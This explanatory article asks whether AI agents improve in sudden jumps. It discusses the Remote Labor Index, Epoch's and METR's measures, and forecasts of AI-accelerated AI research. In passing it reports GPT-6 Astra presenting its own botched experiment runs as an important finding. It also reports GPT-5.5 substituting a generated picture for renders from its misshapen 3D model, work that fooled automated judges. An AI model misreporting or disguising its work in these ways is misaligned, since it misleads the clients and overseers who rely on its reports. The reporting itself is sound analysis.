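# Will AI agents improve in sudden steps, and what would that mean for timelines?

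## What would count as a step-change in AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools to work through a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent opens files, runs programs, checks the results and tries again. The software around the model that supplies its tools and memory and runs this loop is called the scaffold. Agents have improved quickly, and AI researchers disagree about whether they will keep improving gradually or in a few sudden steps.

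One example of this work is a freelance job for a client who wanted marketing material for a new design of wireless earbuds. The client asked for short animations showing the silicone tips, the stem that swaps out for a fresh battery, the charging case and the left/right markings. The client supplied five images: three views of the earbuds, one of the battery mechanism and one of the case. A professional delivered five video clips and 3D models of the earbuds and case. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave the same instructions and files to AI agents, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which failed the job.

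The earbuds are one of 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article from Welingelichte Kringen, reports that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in the ranking of 10 November 2026. Whether this apparent leap was a step-change depends on which quantity jumped and what the jump is compared with.

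### Capability, coverage and use

"Agents are getting better" can mean that the underlying model has improved (capability), that agents can complete a larger share of a specified set of human tasks to an acceptable standard (coverage), or that people give them more work (use). The automation rate measures coverage. These quantities influence one another, but any of them can change while another stays the same.

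To measure capability, Mazeika and colleagues also showed evaluators pairs of AI deliverables and asked which came closer to satisfying the brief. They converted the answers into Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The human professional's score is 1,000. The agents scored from 411 to 509, with newer models generally ahead, but each finished fewer than 3% of the projects. An agent that delivers six minutes of an eight-minute video would rank above one that delivers eight seconds, although a client would reject both.

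Much stronger models hit the same limit a year later. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The top performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capability index. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

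Coverage can also change while the model stays the same. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, it completed 0.8% of projects with the one built around a graphical desktop and 1.7% with the one built around a command line. The rate roughly doubled, but only from about two projects to four out of 240, so the result is more an illustration than proof.

Use can rise without any change in capability or coverage, as when a design studio starts sending logo jobs to a model it has had for a year. Capability can also rise without any change in use, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading AI models, points out that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. An agent that climbs from 60% to 90% on such a task has improved enormously but may still get none of the work.

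Hong and colleagues attribute the gap between AI's impressive test scores and its modest economic effects mostly to how tests are designed and used, rather than to slow adoption. Test-writers favour tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. Developers also sometimes train toward the tests. These practices make scores overstate the range of tasks AI can do, regardless of how quickly people adopt it.

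### How large is a step?

The definition in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) works well for agents. AI Impacts, a research group that collected historical records of technologies from ships to explosives, measures a jump by how many years sooner it came than it would have at the previous rate of progress. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the progress came 95 years early.

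A step-change is a gain far larger than the earlier trend predicted for the same interval. Its size is the amount of time that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 10 years as a moderate discontinuity and one of at least 100 years as a large one. Those thresholds suit technologies with long records, such as bridges, but useful records of AI agents go back only a few years, so months are often the better unit.

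Two other patterns look similar from a distance. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, and a curve can also be fast without ever departing from its own trend. Here are three invented series of a capability score, read every three months:

| Pattern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but steady | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Acceleration | 100 | 102 | 104 | 114 | 124 | 134 |
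| Step-change | 100 | 102 | 104 | 124 | 126 | 128 |

The steady series ends highest, and its readings could all have been predicted by extending a straight line. In the bottom row, the fourth reading rises 20 points instead of the 2 expected from the trend. That is ten quarters of progress in one, so it came nine quarters, or 27 months, early. Then the old rate returns. The fourth reading in the middle row is also ahead of trend, by a year, but only later readings show whether it was a small jump or the start of a faster pace. By the sixth reading, this accelerating series has overtaken the one that jumped, so the distinction matters a great deal for predicting when later advances will come.

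A single event can cause both a sudden jump and faster progress afterwards. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

Whether an advance counts as a step-change depends on the earlier trend it is compared with, and choosing that trend takes judgement. Nobody can check a claimed step-change in AI agents unless the claim names the trend that was broken. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers decide, for each new record, whether earlier progress was linear or exponential and from what date to count it. These choices can change the result enormously. The *Great Eastern*, an exceptionally large Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been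 growing exponentially, and 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

Starting from zero causes a different problem. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases because, if progress is measured by the number of units that exist, the first unit of any new product counts as infinitely many years of progress. A test on which every agent scored nothing until one scored 3% has the same flaw. AI Impacts also doesn't strictly count a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, as a discontinuity, because each turn of the loop would be only a little faster than the last. A fast enough acceleration would still feel much like a jump to the people living through it.

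### Comparing gains near 0% and near 100%

Percentages are an awkward way to measure step-changes. A move from 50% to 67% is about seven times as large as a move from 2.5% to 5% in percentage points, but it is smaller in proportion, since it is an increase of a third rather than a doubling.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, can avoid this problem. An agent with a 2.5% success rate has a ratio of 0.025/0.975, or 0.0256, and log-odds of −3.66. At 50% the ratio is 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 90% the ratio is 9 and the log-odds are +2.20.

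| Success rate | Successes to failures | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 to 39 | −3.66 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | about 2 to 1 | +0.71 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

On the log-odds scale, the moves from 2.5% to 5% and from 50% to 67% are nearly the same size, 0.72 and 0.71, because each roughly doubles the number of successes per failure. The scale is symmetrical, so going from 95% to 97.5%, which halves the agent's failures, is also worth 0.72. But equal steps in log-odds don't add equal amounts of finished work. Out of 240 projects, the first move adds 6 finished projects and the second adds about 41.

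### Two yardsticks for capability

Log-odds are convenient, but the case for them also comes from how Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 165 is not "10% more capable" than GPT-5.

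The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* ties a model's expected score on a benchmark to its capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Rearranging it gives:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. If the formula holds, each extra point of capability raises the log-odds on a given benchmark by the same amount, wherever the model starts, but that amount varies between benchmarks. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The S-shaped curve is an assumption that Epoch borrowed from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams, and real benchmarks may not follow it exactly. A common scale still makes it possible to look for changes of pace across many tests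 at once, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations among the index's uses.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length where the curve crosses 50%.

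METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of this number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents typically finish several times faster. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The test tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most jobs, so an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job with an eight-hour day.

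A single horizon estimate is also too imprecise to reveal a modest step. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings, which is roughly two years of progress at METR's reported long-run pace of one doubling every six to seven months. A jump worth several months could go undetected within that interval, and an unlucky choice of tasks could make it look as if a jump had happened when it hadn't. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since the same errors affect both, but the newest models are the hardest to measure. METR now labels any value above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

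### Timelines to what?

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or coverage. Ideally it is a probability distribution, such as 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by 2035, rather than a single year. In the discussion that follows, "near term" means by the end of 2028.

People who seem to disagree about timelines often have different milestones in mind. One candidate is agents that can complete most remote tasks, meaning work that a person can do entirely at a computer. But "most" could mean 51% or 90%, which are more than two units of log-odds apart. The milestone also depends on which tasks are counted. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs a team or conversation with the client, so an agent could score 100% on their index and still fall short at tutoring or project management. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of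 those jobs.

Another milestone is automated AI research, in which AI develops the next AI. It covers a much narrower range of tasks, but it could set off the feedback loop described above. Even for a specific milestone, the date is uncertain. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single uncertain parameter moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

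The vaguest milestone is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines it as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work done at a computer, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. The definition explicitly excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Someone who defines AGI as a machine that could replace nearly any worker might accept all the same test results and still put the date decades away.

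AI agents can also get closer to one milestone without getting closer to another. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. A step-change confined to coding could therefore bring automated AI research much closer without bringing the earbuds animation any closer.

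## How much paid work can agents complete today?

In November 2026, the best AI agent finished 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to a standard a client would accept. That same month, Hong tried six leading models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff and found none good enough. These findings are compatible because the tests use different tasks and different rules for deciding when a job is done.

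### How the Remote Labor Index works

To build the index, Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from the freelancers who had done them. They started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and ruled out those that don't suit a standard test, which left 43. They advertised in each category and recruited 358 freelancers, who had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform. The freelancers supplied 550 past projects, at an average price of $41. The team added a few dozen projects that fell outside Upwork's categories or came from work published online. After several rounds of checking, 240 projects remained, covering 23 of the 64 categories.

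Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The projects include game development, product design, architecture, audio production and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, and the work was worth over $140,000 at the prices they reported. A few very large jobs account for much of that. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

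Three human evaluators judge each of the agent's deliverables. Each evaluator decides whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it, or accept it and prefer it to the professional's, and the majority verdict counts. Evaluators have up to 20 minutes per project and took about 11 on average in the first round. They judge the work as a whole because Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed marking schemes and found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

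In the first round, the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agreed on which projects deserved to pass, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942). Mazeika and colleagues did re-check every deliverable that the evaluators had marked as a success, which guards against undeserved passes. They also expected agreement to fall as agents improved and their mistakes became harder to spot. The evaluators' consistency matters much more now that two in five projects pass.

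The human score is 100% by definition, because the professional's own work sets the pass mark. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably do worse than the first on some projects, so an agent could be as good as an ordinary competent freelancer and still score well below 100%.

### The scores since October 2025

These are the best scores at four points in time. The last two columns are arithmetic from the published rates.

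| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2% to 7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35% to 48% |

The scores for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that developed the index with the data company Scale AI. The November score comes from a table in *Claude Fable 5.2* by Anthropic, which makes the model and so has an interest in the result. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, so the top-scoring model finished nearly twice as many projects as either.

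The ranges in the table allow for luck in which 240 projects ended up in the test. For Fable 5.2, the standard error is √(0.4125 × 0.5875 / 240), or 3.2 percentage points, and doubling it gives a margin of about 6 points either way. (The table uses Wilson's formula, a variant that also works for scores near zero.) Another 240 projects of the same kind could easily have produced a score of 37% or 46%, but almost certainly not 21%. Opus 5.5 completed 51 projects and GPT-6 Astra completed 50, which is no real difference.

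Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives 230 private projects as the basis of the ranking, with the other 10 open to the public. But no whole number of projects out of 230 rounds to 20.8%, whereas 50 out of 240 does. The other published rates also fit 240.

Some news reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% rather than 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 passes out of 218. If the model had failed the other 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%, so the later score of 15.8% suggests that it passed about three of them.

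The agents in the table also worked under different conditions. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was running each model in a stronger scaffold, with up to 24 hours per project and a spending limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Part of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from a better setup rather than better models. Most projects didn't reach the spending limit, but $150 is three-quarters of what the median project cost when a person did it.

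The automation rate counts every project equally, whatever it pays. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those six were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Most of them were among the cheaper projects. We can't tell from the automation rate alone whether the same is true of the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 passed.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that the RLI result alone shows that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible. This is probably right, but the totals don't quite prove it. The other three models in Anthropic's comparison passed 51, 50 and 43 projects. If these were all different projects, they could include every project that Fable 5.2 completed. Heavy overlap is much more likely, since current models tend to have similar strengths. Clients can choose a different agent for each job, so the share of projects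 that some agent can do is at least 41.3% and probably a bit higher.

### Which projects pass, and which fail?

Agents had few successes in October 2025, and most involved sound, images or text. Mazeika and colleagues report that agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the backing track, and produced acceptable logos and advertisements. The agents also wrote reports and programmed interactive charts.

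Evaluators complained of poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next, in 14.8%. One deliverable could have several of these faults. A person would have caught many of them by looking at the finished file. Agents were bad at checking their own work in this way, especially on buildings, games and websites, which need to be viewed from several angles or tried out.

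By July 2026 the mistakes had become subtler. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one. Fable 5's ring looked far better than any earlier agent's, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. Its animated advertisement for a tree-care company moved more smoothly and was better synchronized with the voiceover than older models' versions, and its floor plan for a bathroom renovation was more accurate. The Center for AI Safety still considered none of the three acceptable as finished work.

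How hard a job is for an agent doesn't closely match how hard it is for a person. In July, agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a professional hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time video game by playing it. Across the whole index, agents were no more likely to fail projects that took people longer.

### Why do automated judges give higher scores?

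Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge was an agent that inspected both sets of files in professional software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers set its strictness using work from four older agents. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of that work, and with the right threshold the judge passed about 3%.

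They then gave it work from two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Its pass rates were too high by factors of 2.9 and 2.3.

GPT-5.5's bathroom renovation shows how this can happen. The client asked for a realistic picture of the redesigned room, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive one. But it made the picture with an image generator instead of from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator could discover this only by examining the 3D file. Agents still use 3D software poorly, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults that an AI worker misses in its own output.

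This probably also explains why the judge did well on older agents. A corrupt file or a cartoon made of basic shapes is easy to reject. Once agents learn to produce work that looks right at a glance, a judge that checks mostly superficially will score it too highly, and the error will tend to grow as models improve. A test marked by AI could therefore show a large rise in coverage when the real rise was modest.

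The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. That makes it useful for ranking agents, but not for estimating how much of a client's work each could do.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch's test comes closer to measuring whether an agent could replace a particular employee. In the October version, six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no help.

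Hong and colleagues graded the work on the same points they would use to assess a human colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The highest score was 65%, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The points the agents earned may also have been the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they are about two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

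In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the final write-up could easily have believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's visual style but still produced a graph so crowded that it was hard to read. Epoch's own designer had made a simple one.

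The agents were better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear, than at work that required them to decide what was worth doing. Hong included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the November round, but the overall conclusion didn't change.

However, Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what agents still can't do, but a test that drops tasks once agents master them will always make agents look unable to do the job. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are also a small sample. Epoch's result is good evidence that agents can't yet do a skilled research job from end to end, but only weak evidence about how much of that job they can do.

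### Other tests of professional work

AI models do better on *GDPval*, which OpenAI released in 2025. It covers shorter tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, and Mazeika and colleagues describe AI models as already close to human parity on them. OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

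The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and reports Elo scores instead of a percentage of tasks completed. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 1,853, which was 130 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a judge would prefer Fable 5.1's work to Fable 5's about 68% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−130/400)) = 0.68. Like the RLI's Elo scores, these scores don't measure how often a client would accept the work.

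Relative scores like these can even rank models differently from the RLI. Opus 5.5 is still ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, according to thezvi, although it completed only about half as many RLI projects. An agent can be slightly better than another at writing a polished report but much worse at making a usable 3D model.

Artificial Analysis also built *AA-Briefcase*, which imitates office projects that last several weeks. An agent has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In the first results, reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 met more of the marking criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on just 3% of the 91 tasks. Stronger models tended to satisfy the obvious requirements but miss details that could be found only by combining several files.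 By November, Fable 5.2 was meeting 66.1% of the criteria in a revised version of the test, according to Anthropic.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, all with verifiable outcomes. The top-scoring agent on its leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 56 of them (45.9%). The margin of error is about 9 points, so the next four agents, all above 41%, may be just as good.

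GPT-6 Astra has taken four of these tests:

| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Projects that human evaluators judge at least as good as a professional's | 20.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Tasks that pass | 42.6% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Marking criteria met | 52.0% |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Marking criteria met | 65% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tasks, but the scoring rule makes a large difference even when the tasks are the same. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% of the tasks but has an overall score of 73.1%. The same model met Epoch's standard on no tasks, so the choice of figure can make agents sound either impressive or useless. For estimating coverage, the most relevant figure is the share of whole tasks that meet a fixed human standard. The RLI comes closest to that, because human judges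 compare the work with what a professional delivered.

### Why isn't 41.3% a share of all work?

The RLI's figure applies to 240 projects that aren't a random sample of paid work. They come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as getting a website to appear higher in search results. They also excluded work that was hard to inspect in their web-based evaluation system, such as back-end programming for websites. Agents are good at programming, so not every exclusion makes the test easier for them.

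The mix of tasks in a test can change an agent's score a lot. An agent that can do 60% of design jobs and 10% of legal jobs will score 55% on a test that is nine-tenths design and one-tenth law, but 35% on one that is half of each. Real differences between fields may be at least this large. Fable 5.2 scores 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, according to thezvi, while GPT-6 Astra, which passes half as many RLI projects, scores 8.6%. The scoring rules also differ, so these numbers don't show exactly how much harder legal work is, but they are a good reason not to apply a score from freelance design and media projects to a law firm.

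Even within the fields that the RLI covers, its projects are better specified than ordinary freelance work. The professional who did each job also supplied the brief and input files, and the researchers checked that these contained everything needed to finish it. Real clients often leave out important details, change their minds, or don't know what they want until they see a draft. A logo designer, for example, may spend much of a job finding out what the client dislikes about early drafts. Agents in the RLI don't have to do this work because they start with a complete brief.

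## Has progress come in jumps so far?

Large, sudden jumps in technology have been rare. In an early count, AI Impacts had verified about five cases in which a single advance equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and it knew of several other likely cases. It counted only advances on natural measures of things people want, since almost any new product is a leap on some measure that nobody cares about.

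One example from AI is computer chess, where the best program's rating jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. The jump is obvious on a chart, but it is only about half the size AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

AI Impacts also considered arguments that AI would be an exception. One was that humans are far more successful than other apes despite a small evolutionary distance, so a small improvement in AI might also have enormous effects. AI Impacts replied that evolution wasn't selecting for most of the things humans turned out to be good at, and that engineers who aim directly at those abilities would probably get the intermediate stages too. It found no argument strong enough to conclude that a large jump is more likely in AI than elsewhere, but it regarded the question as open. It would have raised its estimate of the chance of a large jump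 if recent AI progress had included a substantial one on a measure that people were already trying to improve.

This base rate is less helpful for AI agents than it sounds, because it covers only very large jumps. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a jump worth ten years of progress at the recent rate would be 140 points, nearly four times the rise since September 2024. A jump worth one year would be much too small for AI Impacts' list, but it would matter a lot for forecasts of the next three years.

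### Faster growth since 2024

The best-supported change in the pace of AI progress is an acceleration around April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain because Epoch has little confidence in its scores for models from before 2023.

A later analysis by Epoch AI dates the faster trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the top score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. The five-month difference between the two starting dates isn't very important, because Epoch's method looks for a single break in the trend and, as Epoch acknowledges, real accelerations may be more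 gradual.

Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve to the data, including a single straight line, two separate straight lines, and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. It then tested how well each one predicted results it had held back. On three of four measures, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up, and the two separate lines gave the best predictions. This suggests that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, rather than accelerating continuously.

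The newest scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. A line rising from there by 14 points a year reaches 166.6 in early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166. By 10 November the line reaches about 169. thezvi gives Claude Fable 5.2's score as 173.4, which is 4 points above the line, or about three and a half months ahead of it.

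A lead of 4 points could easily be noise. Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model can be about 7 points wide, and its scores shift slightly as it adds new results. The second-placed model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 169.8, almost on the line. Fable 5.2 may be a small jump or the start of a faster trend, but one score isn't enough to tell which.

### Why METR's time horizons can't settle the question

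METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024. Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that they doubled about every seven months until the middle of that year and have doubled about every four months since. That is a 75% increase in the growth rate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the increase at 40% and dated it to October 2024. Both estimates show an acceleration, but its size depends on which models analysts include and the date at which they split the trend.

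The two measures also roughly agree about the current pace. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that ratio, 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

Wiblin points out that METR times people who have never seen the software they are working on. An employee who knows it well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. If employees were ten times faster on every task, each model's horizon would be ten times shorter, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR's estimates would overstate growth only if familiarity saved people a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, which seems plausible.

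The bigger problem is measuring the most capable agents. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the agent fails about half of them. Wiblin reports that METR hasn't managed to design enough tasks that are hard enough for the best agents, which often complete work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Two models with true horizons of 20 and 40 hours might therefore get similar results, so METR's chart couldn't show whether the latest models were a jump.

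### Programmers changed their minds in December 2025

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin says tens of thousands of others similarly changed their minds after using Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. They found they could give it a sizeable project, leave, and come back to something that worked.

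Neither measure of capability jumped in November 2025. The ECI trend line that starts from o1 reaches about 155.5 in the middle of that month, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, scored 154. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November. That is 1.08 doublings in three and a half months, compared with about 0.9 at a four-month doubling time. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

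Opinion alone is weak evidence of a change in the technology. GPT-5 was also on trend in August, yet the public treated it as a flop. Wiblin notes that enthusiasm for AI has risen and fallen since 2021, partly for reasons unrelated to what the systems could do.

But the market for AI chips also changed in December. By July, the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen by 50%, even though better chips were available and the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. Wiblin thinks this was probably because AI's usefulness had grown faster than the supply of chips could. So demand probably rose sharply while measured capability stayed on trend. His explanation is that agents had become just reliable enough that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself.

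### Was Claude Mythos a jump or an acceleration?

Anthropic tracks its own models on an internal version of the ECI. Their scores rose steadily for two years. Then, in the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview delivered roughly six months' progress in three months, which put it three months ahead of the earlier trend. Wiblin found this more shocking than anything else in Anthropic's release documents, because AGI would arrive twice as fast if that pace continued.

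About two months later, Anthropic announced an improved version under the names Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The gain over those two months matched the old rate, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos in their research. Wiblin concluded that Mythos was probably a one-off jump caused by its unusual size, and that similar jumps would follow whenever a company trained a much larger model. But he stressed that he had only two data points, and that it would not be especially shocking if the next release showed progress speeding up again.

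New evidence came four months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation, and the data they examined included scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

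If this estimate is right, a single jump at Mythos explains only part of Anthropic's lead over its old trend. A year at 1.9 times the old rate would put Anthropic almost 11 months ahead of that trend, and Mythos accounts for only three of those months. Even a rate of 1.5 times would put it six months ahead. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the shape of the data also suggests more than a single jump. The released models alone could fit one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

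The estimate is fragile, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). At 1.1, Anthropic would be only about a month ahead, less than the Mythos jump alone. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

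Outsiders can't do much to resolve these doubts. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details could help other companies go faster.

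Epoch's public scores give some independent support for a modest acceleration. The top score rose by 19 points in a year, from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025 to Fable 5.2's 173.4, which is about 1.4 times the usual 14. That happens to match METR's figure with other companies included. But nearly all of the extra gain came with Fable 5.2. Until then, the top public score had followed its earlier trend, so the case for an acceleration outside Anthropic depends heavily on one model.

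### Testing the Remote Labor Index against four curves

The best score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the test of 240 freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. We can check whether the last rise was a jump by fitting a curve to the first two scores and extending it to November. The result depends heavily on which curve we choose, because each one assumes that a different quantity changes at a constant rate.

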